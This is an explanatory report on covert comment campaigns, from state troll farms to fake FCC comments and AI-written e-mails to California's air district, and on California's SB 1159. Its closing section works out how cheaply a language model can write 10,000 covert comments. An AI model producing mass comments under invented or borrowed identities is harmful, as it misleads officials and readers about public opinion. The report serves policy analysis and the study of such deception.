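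King and colleagues think the posts were meant to change the subject when people might take to the streets. The posts came in bursts. On the day of deadly riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the Zhanggong office reported creating hundreds of posts on topics such as local economic development. But the largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, came around a festival for honouring the dead, when officials might praise martyrs even without a fear of protests. The researchers say the authorities also fear protests at that festival. The posts may have been meant both to honour martyrs and to distract people, and the study did not measure whether they distracted anyone.

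### Russia: quotas, shifts and invented Americans

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, staged arguments, whereas Zhanggong's officials avoided them. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman whose catering companies had Russian government contracts, funded it. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, credits Russian reporters with exposing the agency's managers and fake accounts within weeks of its creation in 2013.

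Marat Burkhard, a blogger who spent two months there, described the work to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. His department posted on the forums of Russian towns. Each employee earned 45,000 roubles a month and had to write 135 comments of at least 200 characters in a 12-hour shift, about one every five minutes. They worked in threes. One played a "villain" who criticised the authorities, and the other two corrected him, one with a picture and the other with a link. The trio repeated this on 35 forums, inserting set keywords for search engines to pick up. Burkhard doubted that real people read any of it.

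The agency's American operation was more ambitious. In the February 2018 indictment *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that more than 80 employees were working on it by July 2016. They worked shifts that matched American time zones and had lists of American holidays. Managers checked whether posts sounded authentic and told staff to "use any opportunity to criticize Hillary". One reviewer complained that too few posts in "Secured Borders", a Facebook group the agency ran, criticized Hillary Clinton. By September 2016 the monthly budget exceeded $1.25 million, although that also covered work aimed at Russians and at other countries.

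Some of the people spreading the agency's messages were real Americans who did not know whom they were helping. According to the indictment, the agency used sock puppets to pay one person to build a cage on a truck for a Florida rally and another to dress as Clinton in a prison uniform. After the election, the agency organised a New York rally supporting Donald Trump and another protesting against him, both on 12 November. Prosecutors said the agency aimed to sow discord in general and, by 2016, to help Trump.

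### South Korea: the organisers go to prison

South Korea is unusual because its courts imprisoned the people responsible for its comment campaign. On 11 December 2012, eight days before a presidential election, opposition politicians and election officials gathered outside a Seoul flat where an agent of the National Intelligence Service (NIS) had been posting political comments. Five days later the police announced that they had found no evidence of such comments, and the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye, then won the election.

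Investigations showed that psychological warfare staff at South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) had been praising the conservative government and attacking its opponents on forums, news sites and Twitter. An internal inquiry in 2017 found that the NIS had also run as many as 30 teams of civilians. Won Sei-hoon, who led the agency during the campaign, had passed down instructions in regular meetings. He said the work was a defence against North Korean propaganda.

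Prosecutors at one stage attributed 1.2 million tweets to the agency, but the courts accepted far fewer, because it was hard to prove who controlled each account. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that two files listing accounts, taken from an agent's e-mail, were inadmissible, and sent the case back for a new hearing. Won finally received a four-year sentence, which the Supreme Court upheld in April 2018.

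Identity checks had not prevented the campaign. Large South Korean websites had to verify their users' identities from 2007 until August 2012, when the Constitutional Court struck down the rule. The civilian teams were made up of real people, who could pass such a check.

The next scandal involved the other side of politics. A blogger called Kim Dong-won, better known as Druking, led a group that supported Moon Jae-in, who became president in 2017. The group used a program named King Crab to press the like and dislike buttons on other people's comments under news articles, and wrote hardly anything itself. The sites ranked comments by these votes, so the program could move a favourable comment to the top. Asia Economy's *Supreme Court's Final Verdict on 'Whitelist' Kim Ki-chun and 'Comment Manipulation' Druking* puts the total at about 1.4 million comments on some 80,000 articles. Even if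 all of those comments were sincere, the votes misled readers about how many people agreed with them.

Moon's party helped to expose the group by complaining to the police in early 2018 about hostile comments, which turned out to come from former allies who had fallen out with the government. Druking received three years in prison, and a special prosecutor also charged Kim Kyoung-soo, a provincial governor close to Moon, according to Asia Economy. An appeal court convicted Kim over the comments but acquitted him of breaking election law by offering the group a diplomatic post, Cho reported in *'Comment Manipulation' Kim Kyung-soo Sentenced to 2 Years in Appeal Trial*.

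In July 2021 the Supreme Court upheld the governor's two-year sentence, which removed him from office and barred him from elections for nearly seven years (Kim, 2021, *Top court confirms South Gyeongsang Province governor's 2-year jail term*). The offence was obstruction of business, by sending more than 88.4 million false signals, according to Daum News' *Ruling camp should apologize*. Prosecutors therefore did not have to show that any voter had changed their mind. A later government pardoned the governor and restored his political rights in August 2024, before the ban had run out.

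### The US military's campaign against Chinese vaccines

In 2020 the US military began posing as Filipinos online to discredit Chinese medical aid. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) identified at least 300 accounts on Twitter, now X, that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. Almost all dated from the summer of 2020 and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". They attacked masks, test kits and China's Sinovac vaccine, which became the first available in the Philippines.

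Soldiers and contractors ran the campaign from an air force base in Tampa, Florida. A 2019 order from the defence secretary allowed commanders to bypass the State Department, and they went ahead over the objections of at least six senior diplomats. The campaign used other accounts to tell Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that the Chinese vaccine contained pork gelatin. Sinovac said it did not, and many Islamic authorities considered vaccines permissible even if they contained it. A senior officer told Reuters that the planners were thinking about "how we could drag China through the mud", not about public health.

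The White House ordered the military to stop in spring 2021, but some deceptive posts continued into the summer. The Pentagon has since required commanders to work closely with American diplomats and has restricted psychological operations aimed at whole populations. Its audit criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

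| Campaign | Staff | Instructions | Known output | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhanggong, China | Government employees | Positive publicity, especially in emergencies | 43,757 leaked posts | Distract and reassure |
| Internet Research Agency, Russia | Hundreds of paid employees | Quotas, keywords and targets | 135 comments per shift in one department | Support the Kremlin; divide Americans and help Trump |
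| NIS, South Korea | Agents and recruited civilians | Orders from the director | Forum comments and many thousands of tweets | Help conservatives and discredit opponents |
| Druking, South Korea | A blogger's political group | Chosen articles and comments | Votes on more than a million comments | Help one candidate |
| US military | Soldiers and contractors | Discredit Chinese aid | At least 300 accounts aimed at the Philippines | Limit China's influence |

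### How a platform takes down a network

Facebook began using the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in 2018. Its rule on such behaviour could cover even posts as harmless as Zhanggong's patriotic slogans.

1. They start from a lead, such as an odd cluster of accounts or a tip from a journalist, a researcher, a government or another company.
2. They look for links between accounts, including shared IP addresses, devices, administrators and payment details. X's staff used IP addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 accounts to the US military's operation in Tampa.
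3. They decide whether the network meets Facebook's definition, including its requirement for fake accounts.
4. They remove the whole network at once, which gives the operators less chance to adapt.
5. They publish a summary, share information with other companies and outside researchers, and watch for attempts to return.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence about these campaigns. In summer 2022, Twitter and Meta removed a set of accounts that promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East, then gave data on them to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. *Unheard Voice* (2022), the two groups' report, describes sham news outlets, computer-generated faces and accounts that posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute. But the companies did not share their technical evidence, and at first they named only countries of origin. In November 2022, Meta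 reported that it had found links to people associated with the US military.

A takedown also affects only the platform that carries it out. When the two groups published their findings, accounts from the Central Asian campaign were still active on Telegram and two Russian social networks.

Platforms also do not treat every government alike. Facebook had easily identified the U.S. military's fake accounts by summer 2020, according to Reuters, but it warned the Pentagon privately. The military replied that it was using many of the accounts against terrorism, and Facebook left some of them up. Platforms are evidently less likely to remove accounts run by a government they want to cooperate with than accounts run by a company selling followers.

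Twitter made outside checking easier in October 2018, when it published more than ten million tweets from accounts it had linked to the Internet Research Agency and to Iran. Researchers could then study accounts that had already disappeared from the site. They still depended on Twitter to identify the right accounts, and the company never explained its method in detail.

### Indictments without trials

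The 2018 indictment charged 13 Russians and three companies. None of the 13 has stood trial, and Prigozhin, who eventually boasted of founding the agency, died in a plane crash in August 2023. One of his companies, Concord Management and Consulting, sent American lawyers to contest the charges, which let it demand the prosecution's evidence.

In March 2020 the Justice Department dropped the charges against both Concord companies, while the rest of the case remained (Hinck and Maurer, 2020). Prosecutors told the court that Concord had no presence in the United States and "no exposure to meaningful punishment", according to the motion quoted in *U.S. Moves to Dismiss Case Against Company Linked to IRA Troll Farm* (Jurecic, 2020). They also wanted to avoid revealing investigative techniques to the Russians, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Drops Criminal Case Against Russian Company Accused Of Election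 Interference*.

On the deterrence condition, the chance of exposure was high, but the penalty was small for anyone who stayed in Russia. The charges made foreign travel risky for the accused and put detailed evidence on the public record. That evidence includes a September 2017 e-mail in which an employee, Irina Kaverzina, told a relative that the FBI had "busted our activity" and that she was busy covering her tracks. Facebook had announced a week earlier that it had found the agency's advertisements, so exposure also prompted the staff to destroy evidence.

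Lyudmila Savchuk, a journalist who worked undercover at the agency in early 2015, sued it over illegal hiring and pay (Global Voices, 2015). A court awarded her one symbolic rouble. Her lawsuit brought the agency's working conditions before a Russian court, which the American charges could not do.

In the indictment, American prosecutors also alleged that the Russians had obstructed the US government partly by failing to register as foreign agents. But the Russians were posing as Americans, and registering would have revealed who they were. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, was easier to label, and its American production company registered as a foreign agent in November 2017. Facebook and Twitter began labeling state-controlled media in 2020, though Twitter dropped its labels in 2023.

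Those labels gave viewers information they could already have found. In September 2024 prosecutors charged two RT employees with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that hired popular American commentators to make videos. The commentators said they had not known where the money came from. If so, they could not have labelled the videos correctly even if they had wanted to.

### What has closed since 2024

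The United States has since ended much of its work to find such campaigns. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 when Congress let its authority lapse, and the department shut the successor office in April 2025. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had passed leads to platforms. She also limited criminal charges under the foreign agents law to cases resembling traditional espionage. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, halted its work on election disinformation around the same time.

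Supporters of these cuts argued that officials had used the fight against foreign propaganda to push platforms into suppressing Americans' lawful opinions. The Supreme Court rejected one lawsuit making this claim in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the government had gone too far. The objection is much stronger where officials complained about what Americans were saying than where the FBI told a company that an account belonged to a Russian contractor.

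Platforms have cut staff too. X told Australia's online safety regulator that it had reduced its trust and safety staff by about 30% since Elon Musk bought the company, according to figures the regulator published in January 2024. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, had also lost most of its staff by June 2024, after lawsuits and congressional demands for its records.

Two months later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. The Stanford and Graphika researchers had used it to spot sham news pages that gained thousands of followers within weeks and then lost many of them, a sign that the operators had bought fake followers. Meta's replacement is open to approved academic and non-profit researchers but excludes most newsrooms. X ended free bulk access to its data in 2023 and no longer adds to Twitter's public archive of state-run campaigns. By contrast,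 since October 2025 European law has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks in the European Union.

### Did the campaigns change minds?

Most of the evidence suggests these campaigns persuaded few people directly. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory found that the average tweet in the pro-American campaigns received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and that only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared their connection to the US military. Reuters could not determine whether the anti-vaccine posts had discouraged anyone in the Philippines from getting vaccinated. Vaccination there was very low in mid-2021, but many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a controversy over a dengue vaccine.

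The most careful test, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), examined Russian accounts in 2016. It used a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users, who answered questions in April and just before the election and later reported how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these users followed and searched for any from accounts that Twitter had identified as foreign operations.

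An estimated 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the Russian posts on Twitter. But 1% of the users in the sample, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, encountered about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

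Eady and colleagues then compared each person's later answers with their earlier ones. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's policy opinions, their votes, or how far apart they thought the candidates stood. Finding no effect is weak evidence if the study could have missed a large one, so they also calculated how large an effect the data could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion, they could rule out a change of more than 0.2 standard deviations, a size usually considered small.

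For votes, the best estimate was that exposure reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise. The top of that range roughly equals Trump's 0.77-point lead in Wisconsin. However, the range applies only to Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults, and Clinton would also have needed to win states where she lost by more.

The study did not randomly assign exposure to the Russian posts, so people who had many of them in their feeds may have differed from others in ways the survey missed. The researchers knew what was in each feed but not what the user read. Exposure was concentrated among a few people, most of them committed Republicans, so the results depend heavily on that group and might not hold for a campaign that reached undecided voters.

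The study also covers only Twitter. It leaves out Facebook, which estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the agency's posts over two years, and Instagram, where some of the posts urging Black Americans not to vote appeared. It also doesn't cover the rallies or the Russian theft of Democratic Party e-mails.

Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its greatest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Years of argument about whether Russia had decided the election gave people a reason to distrust the result, whether or not the posts had changed any votes. This complicates the case for exposing such campaigns, because a report that omits how few people noticed a network can help its operators by spreading the same distrust.

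## False and automated comments to public agencies, 2017–2026

Governments also receive comments whose true source is hidden, sometimes millions of them. Most rules that US federal agencies propose attract little attention, but in 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on a plan to repeal its net neutrality rules. Those rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging them for faster delivery.

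In May 2021 the attorney general of New York, Letitia James, published her office's investigation of the docket, which found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million of these, all supporting repeal. A 19-year-old college student submitted most of the 9.3 million fake comments that opposed it (Shepardson, 2021). Investigators could not identify who sent about 1.6 million others, many of which gave addresses outside the United States. Only about 4 million of the comments were genuine, so the totals mostly reflected the work of one industry group and one student rather than public opinion.

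### Invented people and borrowed names

According to TidBITS (2021), the student used a disposable e-mail service, a website that generates fake names, and software to submit more than 7.7 million comments. NextTV's *Cos. Working for ISP-Backed Group Scammed Net Neutrality Docket* reports that a spokesperson for the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, mentioned nearly 8 million identical one-sentence comments with addresses from FakeMailGenerator.com. These were almost certainly the student's, and they were easy to group together because they shared the same text and e-mail service.

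The industry's fake comments were harder to recognise because they carried the names and addresses of real people. In January 2017, a few days before Donald Trump became president, a small group of senior broadband executives circulated a plan for overturning the rules. They ran the campaign through Broadband for America, an industry-funded non-profit. Unlike the front groups of earlier decades, it listed members such as AT&T and Comcast on its website, but the campaign's organisers hid the industry's role in the comments.

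Broadband for America relied on lead generators, businesses that collect and sell people's contact details. They were supposed to find about 80% of the supporters through co-registration, in which people signing up for an offer would see an invitation to oppose net neutrality beside it. Law & Crime describes offers of discounted children's films and free trials of "male enhancement" pills. Advertisements elsewhere on the internet were supposed to bring in the rest. Instead, nearly every lead generator copied names and addresses it already had and reported that those people had agreed to comment.

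Broadband for America, an industry group, hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a firm called LCX. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, LCX said its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to submit a comment, but they had persuaded no one. LCX took about 1.4 million of the names from records stolen in a data breach and posted online in 2016. Most of the others came from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding.

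One comment urging the FCC to act carried the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier. A check against a death register might have caught it. But checking that each person existed and lived at the given address would not have stopped most of the industry's fake comments, because the stolen details were accurate. Usually only the people named could say that they had never agreed to comment, and few people search federal dockets for their own names.

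James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had direct knowledge of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. But it found that the campaign's organisers had ignored several warning signs, as NextTV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports.

The FCC voted for repeal in December 2017. The fake comments probably did not decide the matter, since the executives had expected Pai to seek repeal anyway and wanted to give him "volume and intellectual cover". One of them, a former FCC chairman, wrote in an e-mail that Pai should be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". Pai's spokesperson later said that the decision rested on the law and the facts, not on form letters. Even if that is true, the comments could still have made the decision look popular, as they were meant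 to.

### Forty-nine cents a comment

Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on the 8.5 million fake comments, or about 49 cents each. The money paid for the appearance of consent, since a template supplied the words. The student's comments must have cost almost nothing. Someone content to use invented names therefore had little to gain from a language model in 2017 except more varied wording.

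James's office settled with six firms. Insurance Journal (2023) lists the fake comments each firm supplied and what the last three agreed to pay, including sums for authorities in San Diego and Colorado.

| Firm | Fake net neutrality comments | Payment | Payment per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent (2021) | 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 77 cents |
| Opt-Intelligence and React2Media (2021) | 579,000 together | $700,000 together | $1.21 |
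| LCX (2023) | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
| Lead ID (2023) | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |
| Ifficient (2023) | 840,000, bought from other firms | $85,000 | 10 cents |

The payments total about $5.0 million, slightly more than the $4.2 million the campaign cost. If the lead generators had kept all $4.2 million as profit, then by the deterrence condition, *p* × *F* > *G*, the penalties would have deterred them only if they had expected at least an 84% chance of having to pay (4.2 ÷ 5.0). Their real profit was smaller, which lowers that threshold. But the settlements also covered other campaigns, in which the firms had produced more than a million fake comments to agencies and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions. Counting those, the six firms paid about 39 cents per fake comment or signature.

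The financial outcomes also differed greatly between firms. At the campaign's average price, Fluent's comments would have brought in about $2.4 million, so it probably lost money on the job after paying its penalty. Lead ID's comments would have brought in $740,000, but its penalty was only $30,000. Even if intermediaries took nine-tenths of the price, Lead ID would still have received more than twice its penalty. Techdirt (2023) called the second group of settlements a "wrist slap". That description seems fair for Lead ID, though settlements often reflect what a small company can afford.

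The industry itself got some bad publicity more than three years after winning the vote, but it paid no penalty, so the sponsor's expected penalty was zero however likely detection was. James's finding about direct knowledge also gives future sponsors a reason not to ask how a contractor three steps away finds a million supporters so quickly. Broadcasting law had addressed this problem in 1960 by requiring each person in the chain to tell the next about any hidden payment.

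James recommended something similar for comments. According to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021), she proposed that anyone submitting comments on other people's behalf should have to name themselves and everyone who had helped produce the comments. She also wanted advocacy groups to confirm that those people had agreed, legislators to strengthen the laws against impersonation, and agencies to add at least a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. A CAPTCHA might have slowed the student down, but it would not have shown whether Kenneth Langsam wanted to comment, and modern AI systems can solve many such puzzles.

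### Early tests of machine-written comments

In 2017, the data scientist Jeff Kao found more than a million comments in favour of repeal that someone had apparently assembled by swapping synonyms into a single template. Once he saw the pattern, he could identify the whole batch. Language models can write each comment from scratch, so there is no shared template to find.

Max Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes the first well-known demonstration of AI-generated comments to a public agency. In October 2019, Idaho was seeking federal permission to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. Weiss, then a Harvard student, built a bot that used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to generate comments on the request and submit them to the official website. He stopped at 1,001 comments, more than half of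 the total, then told the agency and withdrew them.

Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019) gives the total as 1,810 comments, so the bot had written 55% of them. The website blocked one of Weiss's IP addresses but accepted comments from the others. He also showed 26 comments, some human and some machine-written, to 108 people who had passed a test in recognising bot text. They identified the source correctly 49% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

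The experiment showed that one person could fill most of a small docket with generated comments that readers could not tell from genuine ones. Because Weiss withdrew the comments, it could not show whether officials would have changed their decision. It is also weak evidence of the quality of GPT-2's arguments, because many genuine comments are short and repeat familiar points, and the model only had to match those.

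A year later, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would reply to letters written by a language model, an experiment they describe in an article for Brookings. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers used these letters to train GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, to write more. They then e-mailed letters by the students and by the model to state legislators across the country and compared how often each kind received a reply.

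Legislators answered the students' letters more often, but only by about two percentage points, and on three of the six issues there was no difference. A reply is a modest sign of influence, since an office may answer politely and do nothing, but it does show that staff treated the letter as worth some of their time. Both models were far weaker than today's public chatbots, so the small gap that Kreps and Kriner found has probably closed.

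### Why agencies need not count votes

A federal agency has a defence against mass false comments that a legislator or a shopper lacks, because the law does not require it to follow the majority of comments. It must consider the relevant material and explain its decision, and a court may overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. One engineer who shows that a safety standard relies on faulty data can therefore matter more than a million people who write "I oppose this rule". A federal appeals court said in 1987 that commenters do not prevail by weight of numbers.

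The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, built on this principle in June 2021. It treated mass comment campaigns, computer-generated comments and falsely attributed comments as separate problems. For mass campaigns, it encouraged agencies to use software that groups identical and nearly identical comments, so that officials can read the argument once. For false attribution, it advised agencies to let people report comments that misuse their names, even after the comment deadline, and ask to have the comment or the name removed. It also advised agencies that rely on an argument from such a comment to keep a version without the name in the docket.

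This advice protects people whose names were used without permission, without discarding useful arguments or penalising lawful campaigns. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, which grew out of the research for the recommendation, notes that agencies sometimes receive millions of comments on one proposal, often through such campaigns.

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Febrizio (2023) considered whether chatbots would break this system by flooding it with comments. He thought they were unlikely to cause new kinds of problems, given agencies' existing safeguards. He has a good case on the legal question, because an argument is just as strong or weak when a machine writes it, and automated comments cannot outvote others at an agency that does not count comments as votes.

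Language models can make comments slower to review, even for an agency that never counts them. Grouping software saves time because template comments repeat the same text, but a model can word the same objection in 20,000 different ways. At two minutes each, reading 20,000 comments takes 667 hours, or almost 17 working weeks for one person. Agencies can use language models to sort comments by argument, which would recover much of that time, but officials then have to trust the sorting.

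The other difficulty is false testimony. Officials deciding on a Medicaid rule might reasonably give weight to a patient who describes losing coverage over a missed form, and forty patients with different stories would suggest a pattern. If one lobbyist had used a model to invent all forty patients, the agency would be misled about the facts as well as the level of support. The 2021 advice helps little here unless someone checks whether the patients exist. In 2026 the conference began a new project on how agencies process comments.

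Local boards and elected officials are more vulnerable to false and automated comments than federal agencies are, because they often care how many constituents object, and some need those constituents' votes at the next election.

### Southern California's air district

The best-known recent case concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in Orange County and much of the Los Angeles area. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have set sales targets for electric heaters and charged fees on gas ones, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. Burning gas releases nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The district estimated that the rules would eventually prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

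More than 20,000 e-mails opposing the rules arrived through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The district usually receives only a handful of comments on an item. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, quotes insiders who thought the e-mails had almost certainly influenced the result.

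The article's evidence is weaker than its headline suggests. Public records and district staff confirm that the messages came through CiviClick, but the reporters could not establish how the campaign had used AI. The company's website advertises AI help with writing custom letters, which would explain varied wording, but it does not show which features a client used. A model may have drafted every e-mail, polished some of them, or not been used at all.

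It is also uncertain whether the senders had agreed. The district's cybersecurity staff contacted a small number of them to check. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about theirs. CiviClick did not respond to the newspaper's repeated requests for comment.

Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, but they are weak evidence about the other e-mails. Even if the five people who replied had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unauthorised messages would be about 15% to 95%. People also chose whether to reply, which could have biased the result in either direction. Someone who had never heard of the campaign might have been keener to complain, or might have deleted a strange e-mail about a comment they had not sent. The district said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion.

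The company's own account is at least plausible. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Campaigns & Elections, a trade publication, that the campaign had contacted more than half a million people in the region from a database of advocates; 20,000 responses would be about 4% of them. If those people did agree to send the messages, this was a mass comment campaign with an undisclosed sponsor. Matt Klink, the consultant who took credit for it, did not answer questions about who had paid. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, but this does not prove that the gas company paid for the e-mails.

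Board members had other reasons to vote no. Klink noted that almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the district went ahead, and about 250 people attended the meeting, many of them worried about the cost. The vote was 7 to 5, so the result would have been reversed if two members had changed their minds. The e-mails could therefore have been decisive, but nobody has shown that they were.

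The story became more definite as people retold it. By June 2026 a coalition of California's cities and counties was telling legislators that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the 20,000 e-mails, and that "many" of the supposed senders (in fact three people) had disowned them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the coalition's letter.

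The same analysis cites a San Francisco Chronicle investigation of messages to the Bay Area's air district. The investigation found residents who had not submitted the comments that carried their names, which is direct evidence of false attribution. One of them said, "This was forged." The platform Speak4, which advertises its use of AI, handled a campaign there, but the fact that a letter was forged does not show whether a person or a model wrote it.

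### An inflated count and a letter that changed sides

Regulations.gov, the website through which most US federal agencies collect comments, had a much simpler weakness. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate its count of comments received without writing persuasive text or using stolen names. A reporter or politician who quoted the inflated count in good faith would have given a false impression of public interest, even if the agency had read every real comment carefully.

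AI can also misrepresent people who do want to take part. One AI tool for writing letters about the Paramount merger produced a letter opposing its user's view. A single case does not show how often this happens, but the usual test of consent, whether a person agreed to send a comment, can miss it. Someone who sent a letter under their real name without reading it closely would confirm having taken part, even if the letter misstated their opinion. An advocacy group could guard against this by asking people to approve the final text.

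### California's SB 1159

California's legislature responded to the air district case with SB 1159, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarises the law as making clear that comments at local government meetings must come from real people. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces, is broader than this summary in some respects and narrower in others.

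Several California laws give a "person" or "member of the public" the right to request government records, speak at meetings, or comment on regulations and environmental reviews. The longest part of SB 1159 excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from those terms. Companies and associations still count as "persons" wherever they did before. The Assembly committee admitted that the change's effect was unclear, because no California agency was treating AI systems as people.

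A separate, stronger section bans anyone from knowingly using AI to create the false impression that a human has attended an agency's hearing, sent it information or otherwise dealt with it. This would cover a firm that had a model write letters from invented residents, or from real ones who had not agreed. California's 2018 bot law did not cover this, since it deals only with sales and elections. But the new section states no penalty, so the size of the punishment in the deterrence condition is unspecified unless prosecutors can tie the violation to another law.

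It also applies only to deception that uses AI. LCX copied names from a stolen list and attached them to ready-made comments. A firm that did the same in California with an ordinary database and a template would not break this section, although laws against fraud or impersonation might apply. SB 1159 does not require anyone to reveal who paid for a campaign, so it would not have made Klink name his client even if all 20,000 people in the air district case had agreed to their e-mails.

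Each set of definitions in the law comes with a clause that allows a natural person to use AI "to facilitate the person's own engagement" with an agency, including through assistive technology for people with disabilities. A resident could, for example, have a chatbot turn her notes on a noisy factory into a formal objection. But the volume and frequency of her messages must be "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", and the law sets no numerical limit.

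Agencies may use a "disclosure verification tool" to find out whether AI is present. Another California law requires large AI companies to offer these tools so that people can check whether content came from their systems. The committee describes them as tools for audio, images and video. On that description, they might detect a computer-generated speaker on a video call but would not work on a typed comment. A tool that did work on text would flag the resident's honest objection along with the forgeries.

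Two groups opposed the bill in June: Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance, and the First Amendment Coalition, which defends press freedom and access to government records. They wrote before the committee added the protection for using AI as an aid and the ban on false representation, so those changes address some of their objections.

Their main concern was how officials would decide who is human. Californians may speak at local meetings under an alias and without giving an address. Oakland Privacy argued that officials could not reliably separate real comments from fake ones without intruding on commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that a city could declare an unwelcome critic to be an AI, then leave the critic's comment out of the record or refuse a request for documents. The final text does not specify what evidence officials need to reach that conclusion,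 and it includes no procedure for challenging it.

The coalition also defended people who have good reason to send many messages. A reporter who wants to know how California's police departments use a new surveillance camera might have an AI tool draft and file the same records request with several hundred agencies. Each agency would receive only one request, but the reporter's total would far exceed what an ordinary resident sends. The condition on volume and frequency could count against her, depending on whether a court counts her requests to each agency separately or together. Both groups argued that agencies could already narrow or refuse requests that were too burdensome, whether a person or an AI tool wrote them.

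## AI systems as hidden commenters, 2022–2026

By November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, hidden commenters could already buy accounts, followers and template text. Language models let them produce fluent comments, each worded differently, in most major languages for very little money. The models could also generate replies to strangers' posts, work that the Internet Research Agency had needed shifts of employees to do. Hidden commenters still needed accounts that platforms trusted and readers who cared what those accounts said.

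### What a comment costs

Marat Burkhard earned about $750 a month at the Internet Research Agency, at the exchange rate of early 2015. If he worked 15 shifts a month and met his quota of 135 comments in each, he wrote 2,025 comments a month for roughly 37 cents each. That is in the same range as the 49 cents per comment that the broadband industry's campaign paid in 2017. At Burkhard's rate, 10,000 comments would cost about $3,700.

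AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million tokens that the model read and $10 per million that it wrote. Suppose that for each comment the model reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and earlier discussion, then writes 150 tokens, or a little over 100 words. The cost is

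(1,000 × $1.25 + 150 × $10) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00275,

or $27.50 for 10,000 comments. Prices differ between models and change often, but even at ten times this price the text would cost only $275.

Burkhard's wage also covered logging in and posting. A campaign that uses a model still needs accounts and somebody to run them. Cambridge University researchers who track the trade in fake accounts reported in December 2025 that verifying one by text message cost an average of 26 cents with an American phone number and $4.93 with a Japanese one.

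The table compares two campaigns in which 1,000 accounts post ten comments each. One employee, paid the same wage as Burkhard, runs the model's accounts for a month. Both campaigns buy a million advertising views at an assumed $5 per thousand.

| Cost of 10,000 comments | Paid writers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $3,700 | $27.50 |
| Running the accounts | Included in wages | $750 |
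| 1,000 accounts verified with US numbers | $260 | $260 |
| Advertising | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $8,960 | About $6,040 |

The model cuts the cost of writing by more than 99%, but the cost of the whole campaign by only about a third. If the campaign needs no advertising because someone will read the comments anyway, the model cuts the total cost by about three-quarters.

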